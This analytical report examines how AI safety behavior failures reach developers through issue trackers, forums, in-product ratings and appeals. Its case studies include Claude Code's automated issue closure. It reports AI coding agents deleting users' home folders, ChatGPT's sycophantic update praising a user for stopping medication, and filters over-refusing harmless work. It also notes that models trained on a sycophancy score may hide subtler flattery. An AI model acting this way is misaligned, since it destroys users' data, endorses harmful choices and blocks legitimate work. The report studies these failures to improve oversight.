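# Public issue trackers as feedback channels for AI safety behavior failures

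## What a safety behavior failure is and where people report it

A safety behavior failure occurs when an AI system, or a filter around it, is more or less cautious than it should be. AI developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI also run automated filters around them. Both the models and the filters make mistakes, and people outside the company often encounter them first. They report these mistakes on forums, on social media, through buttons inside the product, and on public issue trackers, where anyone can open a numbered report (an issue) about a piece of software and others can comment on it.

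In April 2026, a programmer working on a work scheduler for an industrial assembly line typed "hello!" to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and got an error message citing Anthropic's usage policy. The programmer was using Cursor, a code editor that gives access to several companies' models, and complained on Cursor's forum in the thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*. Others there had gotten the same error while building a web calculator or changing a flag from true to false. A Cursor employee replied that the filter was Anthropic's, that its cybersecurity checks were stricter for Opus 4.7 than for the previous version, and that it checks the whole conversation and the codebase. Checking that much context would explain how a greeting could trigger the filter.

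In July 2026, the opposite error occurred when OpenAI's model GPT-5.6, working through the company's coding tool Codex, deleted files that users wanted to keep. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, explained that the model tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's home folder, to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the home folder by mistake (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most of these users had given Codex full access to their machines without a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said that this should not happen even in unprotected mode.

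The blocked greeting is an over-refusal, in which a system blocks, declines or degrades a harmless request. The deletion is an under-refusal, in which a system complies with a request, or takes an action, that it should have declined or checked first. Researchers often apply these terms only to questions and answers, as *AOR-Bench* (2026) does in its tests of models that take spoken input. The definitions must also cover actions once a model can run commands.

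*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones. Refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, while several models kept harmful compliance near zero. Because the study compared different models, it does not rule out a trade-off within any one of them, and a developer who loosens a given filter will usually let more harmful requests through. Still, the result means that a complaint about over-refusal need not be a request for less safety.

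### Three places where the error can arise

The first is the model's training. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful queries paired with refusals, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to those pairs. The model learns to associate refusal with both harmful wording and ordinary language that appeared in the same queries, so it also refuses harmless requests that share the ordinary wording. In one example from *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3-8B declined to create a website because its content would be debatable. The remedy in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* is more training that takes the harmless cues into account.

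A safety classifier is a separate automated system that flags requests, outputs or actions it judges risky. When it flags a harmless one, that is a false positive. Cursor's users saw an error message, while OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex, describes monitors that send suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. This switch is called a fallback. In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier screens each tool call, meaning each action the agent tries to take (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Developers can correct a classifier without changing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic updated the biology safeguards around its model Claude Fable 5 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

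Errors also come from the product's rules and instructions. The most important of these here is the system prompt, standing text that the product supplies to the model along with the user's words. *AOR-Bench* ran the same models under three system prompts and got noticeably different over-refusal rates. A prompt urging scrutiny raised refusals in some models and had little effect in others, and it even lowered refusals for certain categories of request. In the thread *Regression* on the discussion site Hacker News, a poster reported that Anthropic's hosted agents received a reminder to check for malware each time they opened a file, and treated it as a ban on editing code.

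An instruction is the quickest of the three to change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction limiting the length of answers that the company added on April 16 and removed on April 20. The instruction had hurt code quality, not safety, but the repair for a safety failure would be the same. Permission settings also belong to this layer. OpenAI responded to the deletions by updating its documentation, steering users toward safer modes and adding safeguards, although the model itself had made the mistake.

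Users can rarely tell which layer failed. One person in the Cursor thread was sure Cursor was at fault, but the employee who replied attributed the fault to Anthropic. A report that blames the wrong layer may reach people who can't fix the problem.

### The channels

| Channel | Who can see the report | Evidence it usually carries | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tracker | Anyone | Steps, software version, logs, later comments | The developer's engineers, automated scripts, other users |
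| Forum | Anyone | Error text, sometimes a request ID | Other users, and staff of whichever company runs the forum |
| Social media | Anyone | A short account, perhaps a screenshot | The public, journalists, sometimes the developer's staff |
| In-product feedback | The developer | Anything from a bare rating to a full transcript | The developer's staff |
| Support ticket or appeal | The developer | Account details and the particular block | Support or safeguards staff |
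| Bug bounty | The developer and the bounty platform, unless they allow disclosure | Steps to reproduce the flaw and proof of its effect | Security staff |
| Incident database | Usually anyone | A summary, often of press coverage | Researchers and policymakers |

On a tracker or forum, users can confirm or contradict each other's reports. Cursor's bug report form asks for the model, the software version, steps to reproduce the problem and a request ID, which lets whoever holds the logs find the exact exchange. Several people supplied all of this, but Cursor could not change the filter. One of them asked whether there was any way to reach Anthropic directly.

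Social media posts reach more people than issue tracker reports but contain less detail. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that the investor Matt Shumer wrote on X that GPT-5.6 had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and that the developer Bruno Lemos then reported losing a production database. Sottiaux confirmed the problem after an internal investigation. People also post publicly when they can't find a better channel. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It concluded that even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, which is partly why many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) end up on social media.

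In-product feedback can carry the best evidence. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the /feedback command in Claude Code sends the company the full conversation, including code, and the company keeps it for five years. The user can choose to open a public GitHub issue at the same time. When a user gives a thumbs up or down in Claude's chat product, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, according to its privacy pages. The short survey about how a session is going records only the rating, unless the user agrees to a separate request for the transcript. People outside the company can't count these reports or add to them.

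Appeals are harder to classify because many of them are really applications. People whose legitimate security work is repeatedly blocked can use Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form to apply for an adjustment. The form is for the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a trusted access program that loosens safeguards for users who verify their identity or purpose. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for the lowest tier and two weeks for the next. Approval helps the applicant but does not change the classifier for other users. Anthropic also warns approved users that they may still meet blocks on permitted work. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) offered a separate form for escalating these false positives and promised that a team would review the specific block.

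The route can fail when two companies share it. A user in another Cursor forum thread, *Cyber blocks*, applied to Anthropic, which replied that the request had to go through the platform. Cursor's staff said they were still working on it and that enterprise customers would come first.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report specified kinds of flaw, so its scope determines which failures they have a financial incentive to report. Incident databases cover far more failures, but in much less detail. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of a news article. It records the incident but would not help an engineer much in finding the faulty command.

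### Five steps from failure to fix

A report has to survive five steps before it does any good, whichever channel it takes.

1. Someone notices the failure. An error message is obvious, but a fallback still produces an answer and is easier to miss. When OpenAI wrote its help page, only the API logs and an early test version of the Codex command-line tool showed users that a different model had responded. The company said notices in its other clients would follow within days.
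2. Someone files a report. Many of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes. In the Cursor thread, one person had created an account solely to post about the error.
3. The report stays visible to people who could act on it. Automated closure, in which a script closes an issue because it looks like a duplicate or has gone quiet, can end the process here, and Claude Code's tracker uses such scripts.
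4. A developer can reproduce the failure. For that, Longpre and colleagues note, developers need the model, its version, the route by which the user reached it and the user's location. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.
5. Something changes: the training, the classifier, the product's instructions, or at least the documentation.

Anthropic's account of the Claude Code quality problems shows how long the fourth step can take, even when the developer is looking for the problem. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026, after users complained that the tool had become worse. At first it could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems. The problems had three separate causes. One was a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning.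 Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide this bug, and finding its root cause took more than a week. Anthropic credited the fixes to people who had used /feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

Developers rarely state the link between a report and a change this clearly. The Hacker News poster who complained about the malware reminder believed Anthropic had fixed it once before only because of a discussion on that site, but offered no evidence.

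### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A developer's tracker is likely to receive mostly reports of false positives, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. It therefore blocks about 10,095 requests in all, and about 99% of those blocks are false positives.

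In general, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags. The share of blocks that hit harmless requests is then

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp].

With p at one in 100,000, the share of blocks that are false positives depends mostly on how rare harm is. Even if the classifier caught every harmful request, that share would be 99%. Cutting f to a tenth would reduce false positives to about 1,000 a day, but they would still make up 91% of all blocks. If 1% of requests were harmful, only about 9% of the original classifier's blocks would be wrong. So a stream of complaints about absurd refusals does not prove that a classifier is badly built, since the one in this example allows 999 of every 1,000 harmless requests.

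Now suppose that one wrongly blocked request in 1,000 leads to an issue. The tracker gets 10 reports a day, each representing about 1,000 wrongly blocked requests, and many of the reports will look like duplicates. Nobody outside the company knows the actual ratio, and it changes with how angry people are and how easy it is to file an issue. If the number of issues doubles, the cause could be twice as many false positives or one popular post telling people where to complain.

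Published figures give only part of the missing information. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure combines correct and mistaken triggers, and it counts sessions, which can each contain many requests, so readers cannot calculate f from it.

### Who complains and who does not

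The tracker in the example receives nothing about the five harmful requests that got through. A person whose harmless request is blocked usually knows it and, with work to finish, has a reason to report it. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for weaknesses in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and a safeguard then stopped the work. The post also attacks the verification program for its waiting time, identity document requirement and data retention rules. The complaint is more useful than its tone suggests, because it describes a block on the sort of work that Anthropic means to allow. According to the company's own page, nobody needs the program to patch known issues.

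Someone who obtains harmful help has no such motive to report it. They got what they asked for, and they might lose their account if they reported it. Their victims may never learn that an AI system was involved.

This asymmetry can mislead a developer who relies on complaints to guide changes. Suppose the company in the example loosens its classifier, so that it wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests and catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Issues fall from 10 a day to five, which looks like an improvement, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises from five to 20.

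Damage to the user's own files is an exception, because the person harmed was using the tool and often still has the log. In a similar case before the Codex deletions, Claude Code wiped most of a user's Mac in December 2025. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation to the user, which included the exact command, a deletion of three project folders with the home folder added at the end of the list. Security researchers also search for under-refusals, and some of their findings earn bounties.

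Complaints about over-refusal are also an incomplete record, because people who do not notice a fallback cannot report it and others leave without complaining. Not every complaint is right, either. The person who joined Cursor's forum just to post about the block had concluded that Opus 4.7 was correct to stop the request, because the project could look like an attempt to build bias into a system. Explaining the purpose, with an example, was enough to get the work through.

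## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 and the limits of thumbs ratings

A thumbs-up takes one click, so it is much easier to give than a written report. In April 2025, OpenAI used such ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad decisions, which researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Empty praise is mostly an annoyance, but applauding someone for stopping their medication is an under-refusal, because the model goes along with a decision it should have questioned.

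### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

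Other examples were more worrying. Gerken's BBC article *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reported that a Reddit user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication, and it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on that case. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) reproduced a prompt from an X account that often criticizes AI. The prompt's fictional writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the writer on taking control of their life. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

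Several of these prompts were tests or jokes, so they do not show how often ChatGPT answered people in real distress this way. But they gave OpenAI the exact words that produced the failure, and an engineer could try those words again.

On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the last couple of GPT-4o updates had made the model too sycophantic. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

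OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On May 2, it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with details of the training and the decision to launch.

### How ratings became a reward

To turn a raw model into an assistant, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

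The April update added a signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also changed how the model used memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

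An example with invented numbers shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose a model can answer a message honestly or with flattery, and flatters 20% of the time before this training. The primary signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The ratings signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery's advantage in total reward is

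0.6w − 0.3.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), whose title abbreviates "reinforcement learning from human feedback", sets out a common form of the training, which maximizes reward while limiting how far the model drifts from a fixed starting point. Let β be the strength of that limit. The best solution then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

exp[(0.6w − 0.3)/β].

With β at 0.1 and users' liking for flattery held constant, flattery falls from 20% of answers to about 4% when w is 0.2, but rises to about 45% when w is 0.7.

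People usually rate a reply before they have acted on it, so a bad reply can earn a high rating. Someone who has just stopped taking medication may welcome encouragement, and if they become ill weeks later, nothing connects the illness to the rating. Raters may also share the mistaken belief that a reply supports. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study that used 266 common misconceptions. In that study, models trained to predict human preferences chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one in a non-negligible share of cases.

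OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is reasonable for errors that users can see and dislike, such as code that doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which many users enjoy.

### What OpenAI knew before launch

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, a group that does not include people seeking approval for a bad decision.

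OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get a new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The two accounts conflict on whether staff had identified the problem by name before launch, but they agree that OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI later described this as the wrong call.

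The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied on much the same evidence. If training teaches a model to win approval through flattery, a test that counts approval will record an improvement. The expert testers applied a different standard, which made their objection more valuable than its vague wording suggested. A developer can also measure sycophancy directly and train against it, as OpenAI did for its next major model. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, therefore went too far when he argued on X that sycophancy was "the inevitable result" of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests.

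### What written complaints added

An average approval rate can hide a serious failure even when everyone affected by it objects. Suppose one rated reply in 1,000 endorses a dangerous decision. If every recipient pressed thumbs-down, the overall approval rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a slightly warmer tone in other replies could raise it by more than that. If the recipients liked those replies, approval would rise. A single written complaint that quotes the prompt and the reply is enough to show that this kind of error exists, though not how common it is.

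People outside the conversation can also write complaints. VentureBeat quoted a Reddit post about a friend who was asking ChatGPT about relationship problems. ChatGPT now told the friend that every negative thought was correct and that the couple should break up. The friend may have been satisfied with this advice. People who get harmful help they wanted usually don't complain, but observers like this one, along with people who tested the model on purpose, partly made up for that. On OpenAI's own forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a poster objected to absurd and unearned praise and asked when users would be able to understand day-to-day changes in the model, which the thumbs buttons offer no way to ask.

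Written complaints do not always push a developer toward caution. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model lacked the warmth and rapport they were used to. As *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts, OpenAI quickly brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October Altman announced a version with more of the personality they had liked. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could learn from the complaints what people missed about GPT-4o, but not whether it was wise to bring it back.

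### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its two explanations, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release;
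- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

The clearest evidence of a change came in August 2025 with OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses from the main model were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large reductions, but OpenAI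 did not report GPT-4o's rate in these tests, so readers cannot work out how much sycophancy remained. A model trained on a sycophancy score may also learn to avoid only what the scoring method detects and keep subtler forms.

OpenAI's later tests focused more on the possible consequences of sycophancy. In October 2025, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on ChatGPT's new default models in August 2026, covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, but has no section on sycophancy. It tests those three areas with simulated users whose messages change in response to the model over a long conversation.

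That report also includes a case that tests OpenAI's promise to block launches. In the self-harm simulations, 90.1% of responses from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying subscribers, complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the version it replaced. OpenAI released Sol anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online tests, and said it would monitor the model and investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from live users than to a warning. This time, though, the online tests checked for bad responses and not just user satisfaction, and OpenAI disclosed the decline on the day of the launch. It kept its promise to explain known limitations, but its promise to block launches evidently leaves it a lot of discretion. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described alignment tests that could block even internal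 use of the company's next model, but OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and a security incident.

The GPT-5.6 report also describes a safer way to use feedback. OpenAI collected conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, ran new models on them, and had a separate model with web access check the answers. OpenAI therefore used the flags to choose which conversations to test and relied on the separate model to identify errors.

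For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic measured sycophancy in real conversations. It sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and used one classifier to find those in which people wanted personal advice, and another to judge whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. According to the passage that Willison (2026) quoted, the second classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would miss these two higher rates. After Anthropic added training data on giving guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship advice.

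### Gradual and rare failures

The April update was unusually easy to notice because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, its behavior changed within two days, and people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before.

The version OpenAI restored, which employees called GG, dated from late March and attracted much less attention. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Altman's remark about the last couple of updates also applied to GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI chose GG over an earlier version because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. By then, GG had been in use for about a month without prompting a rollback.

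There were warnings before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. The emails were detailed, but the people who sent them were not complaining. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* also notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while before the update made the problem worse.

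A company that relies on usage figures can mistake this kind of harm for success. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may result from loneliness as well as cause it, but either way, a company that rewards daily use will count these users as satisfied.

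Rare failures are also hard to detect in A/B tests. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT caused them. If a new version raised the rate to 0.10%, a test with 10,000 users in each group would be expected to include seven such users in one group and ten in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would need about 150,000 users in each group. It would also have to look for the signs, and in the spring of 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

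## How Claude Code's issue tracker labels and closes reports

Anthropic takes public reports about Claude Code on GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code and issue trackers. In March 2026 the tracker received about 2,000 new issues a week. AI models read each one first, and scripts later closed many of them. The rules are public because GitHub runs them from files in the same repository as the tracker.

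azkore (2026), in *Claude Code Issue Tracker*, described these files and counted the results as of March 14, 2026. azkore, a GitHub user, asked the questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 gathered the data and wrote the text. The analysis covers only public activity, so it leaves out Anthropic's internal bug lists, private support and any fix that the company made without discussing it on the tracker.

### From filing to locking

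A new issue can go through six steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares it with earlier issues. If any look similar, a bot posts a comment listing them as possible duplicates.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 gives it labels such as "bug", "needs-repro" or "invalid". This model may not comment. "Your only actions are adding or removing labels," its instructions read.
3. If a label starts a countdown to closure, a script posts a comment with the reason and the time limit.
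4. A daily script closes a suspected duplicate three days after the bot's comment, unless the author has given that comment a thumbs-down.
5. Another script runs twice a day. It marks an issue as stale after 14 days without activity, and closes issues whose countdowns have run out.
6. Seven days after an issue closes, a script locks it, and users can no longer comment.

Each label has its own time limit:

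| Label | Meaning | Days until closure | Closed issues with this label, March 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate | Resembles an earlier issue | 3 | 10,069 |
| invalid | Does not appear to be about Claude Code | 3 | 918 |
| needs-repro | Lacks steps to reproduce the problem | 7 | 11 |
| needs-info | Lacks details such as the software version or logs | 7 | 15 |
| stale | Had no activity for 14 days | 14 | 3,147 |
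| autoclose | Marked for automatic closure | 14 | 5,502 |

Only 26 closed issues carried the two labels for missing information, so by the tracker's own labels, incomplete reports account for very few of the automated closures.

Anthropic's script for closing inactive issues is designed to leave alone any issue that has ten or more thumbs-up or that a person has commented on since the countdown began. It also never marks assigned issues as stale. According to azkore, the person who filed a suspected duplicate can keep it open with a thumbs-down. Anthropic does not prominently advertise this option or the ten-vote rule.

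The script closes issues on GitHub with the reason "not planned". A project's staff can choose the same reason when they decide against a change, so a bug that nobody examined can look like one that Anthropic chose not to fix.

Two of the automatic messages could mislead people who report safety behavior failures. When an issue is labeled "invalid", Anthropic tells its author that it doesn't seem to concern Claude Code and directs them to general support. A user whose work triggers a safety classifier sees the error inside Claude Code, but the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers, so the model that labels reports could mark the issue "invalid". The "needs-repro" message begins, "We weren't able to reproduce this." The labeling model can only add and remove labels, so that message may go out when nobody has tried to reproduce the problem.

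### One report, filed twice

Suppose a user reports on June 1 that Claude Code refused to edit a harmless file. The same day, the bot lists an older, unresolved issue as a possible duplicate. The user doesn't know that a thumbs-down would keep the report open, so a script closes it on June 4 and another locks it on June 11.

On June 20 the refusal happens again in a newer version of Claude Code. The user can't add this to the locked report, so they file a second one. Sonnet lists the June 1 report as the possible original, even though a script had already closed that report as a duplicate. The second report is closed on June 23 and locked on June 30.

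If Anthropic has already fixed the problem, or is working on it in the older issue, this does little harm. If the problem persists, the cycle can repeat as long as people keep reporting it. azkore argues that the cycle spreads users' attention over many issues, so no single one becomes prominent enough for a person to review. The ten-vote rule makes this worse, because twelve votes that would protect one issue from the inactivity script protect none when split evenly among four.

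A report that matches no existing issue stays open longer. If it is filed on June 1 and attracts no activity, it becomes stale on June 15, closes on June 29 and locks on July 6. A comment from a person would prevent the closure. However, someone who has filed a complete report has nothing to add while waiting for an engineer, and the script cannot distinguish this silence from a loss of interest. gentic.news' *Claude Code's Auto-Close Policy* (2026), an AI-generated article, advises users to set a reminder for ten days after filing and then comment that the problem still occurs. Such a comment keeps the issue open but gives engineers little new information.

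The article also covers issue #30407, in which a user complained that reports were closing before anyone had looked at them: "Your bot apparently closes everything with no oversight and no recourse." The complaint was labeled "question", received little response, and then closed automatically too, with a message inviting the user to open a new issue if it was still relevant. A commenter quoted by gentic.news objected that opening a new issue would mean copying everything across "field by field".

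The complaint overstates the problem, because nearly 6,000 issues were open in mid-March and people who file issues have ways to stop them from being closed. But users who don't know about these options have no practical recourse, and locking an issue prevents them from replying, which would be the simplest way to object.

### How the rules have changed

The rules used to be stricter. In notes accompanying two changes to the scripts, Anthropic acknowledged problems with how the earlier rules treated users. It wrote in one note that people whose issues were labeled saw only the new label, and then a closing comment days later, "without ever being nudged to respond". Anthropic added the warning comments to fix this.

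The other note described a more serious fault. The closing script checked only the label's date and ignored later comments, so it closed active issues even when users had answered the stale warning. Anthropic had the labeling model remove the label when a person comments, and made the closing script check for comments too. The ten-vote protection had covered only feature requests, so the script could have closed a bug report with hundreds of thumbs-up for inactivity. Anthropic extended the protection to all issues.

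Both changes date from about the second half of February 2026, judging by their numbers, which fall between those of an issue filed on February 11 and one that an Anthropic engineer answered on February 25. Many of the closures counted in March therefore happened under the older rules.

The second change is also a clear case of a public report leading to a fix. In its note on the change, Anthropic names the issue it resolves, #16497, which was about the scripts. A higher-numbered issue dates from January 8, so users had filed #16497 by then, and the fix took more than a month.

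The time limits appear not to have changed in the weeks after the March analysis. A copy of the repository from spring 2026, which includes a later change to the labeling scripts, has the same limits and ten-vote threshold. With that change, the scripts take the issue number from GitHub instead of from the model, so a report containing misleading instructions can't easily get the model to relabel someone else's issue. The copy does not show whether Anthropic revised the rules later in the year.

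### What the March figures measure

Users filed 32,769 issues in about 13 months. Of these, 5,978 were still open, including 3,554 labeled as bugs. azkore estimated that bots carried out between 49% and 71% of closures.

The lower figure counts closed issues labeled "duplicate" or "stale", out of 26,792 closures in all:

(10,069 + 3,147) / 26,792 = 49%.

The higher figure adds those labeled "autoclose" or "invalid", then subtracts about 604 issues that had more than one of these labels:

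(10,069 + 3,147 + 5,502 + 918 − 604) / 26,792 = 71%.

Both figures rely on labels because checking who closed each of the 26,792 issues would have exceeded GitHub's limit on automated requests. Some people close their own issues after seeing "invalid", which makes the higher figure slightly too high. The lower figure may also be too high, because an employee could have closed some of the issues labeled as duplicates. It also doesn't correct for issues with both labels, but doing so could lower it by only about two percentage points. azkore thought the true figure was probably closer to 71%, since spot checks suggested that bots both apply the "autoclose" label and close the issues that have it.

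*Claude Code's 32K Issue Tracker Tells a Story Anthropic Probably Doesn't Love*, an article with slightly different counts, estimates that a person rather than a bot may have addressed about 51% of closed issues. That share falls to 29% with the higher estimate of bot closures, and it will include some issues closed by users rather than Anthropic's staff.

A high rate of automated closure does not necessarily mean a high rate of mistakes. If 50 people report the same crash, closing 49 of the reports as duplicates is sensible, as long as the remaining one stays open and people can still add to it. Measuring mistakes would require comparing a sample of closed issues with their supposed originals, which the March analysis did not do.

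*Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) cites issue #106167, which a developer filed on October 30, 2026, about blocked work. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in a single sequence, so users can have filed at most about 73,400 issues in the 33 weeks after the March count, or about 2,230 a week. The average number of reports per week had grown little since the spring, if at all.

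### The session-rename bug

To see how the tracker handles good reports, azkore looked closely at 12 issues about a fault in Claude Code's list of past conversations. These reports contained more evidence than developers usually get. The fault was not a safety behavior failure, but issues about safety go through the same scripts.

Users can name a conversation with /rename and return to it with /resume. Claude Code stores the name as one line in the conversation's log file. To load the list of conversations quickly, /resume searched for that line only in the last 64 kilobytes of the file, or the last 16 in an earlier version. Three to five exchanges after the naming were enough to push the line out of range, and the name disappeared from the list. In one user's log, the line was 253 kilobytes from the end after three exchanges.

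The first report dates from January 8, 2026. On February 6, a user traced the fault to the 16-kilobyte search, and on February 16 another report gave three causes and a one-line patch. A week later, a user found that version 2.1.53 had fixed the problem but that version 2.1.55, released about three hours later, had reintroduced it. On March 11, a user posted a full explanation of the 64-kilobyte search, worked out from the compiled program. By March 14, the 12 issues had more than 70 comments, none of them from anyone known to work at Anthropic.

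Seven of the 12 had closed by then, four as duplicates, including the January 8 report, and one as stale. The issues containing the February 6 diagnosis and the February 16 patch had also closed, so anyone browsing only open issues would have missed both. This fits the argument that closures scatter evidence.

Closure does not explain the lack of replies, though. The main report, #25090, stayed open from February 11 and collected 20 comments, including the full explanation, but no employee visibly replied there either. A related issue about missing conversation history, #27242, had 45 thumbs-up, far more than it needed for protection from closure. An Anthropic engineer thanked its author on February 25 and promised to raise the problems with the team, but had posted no follow-up by March 14.

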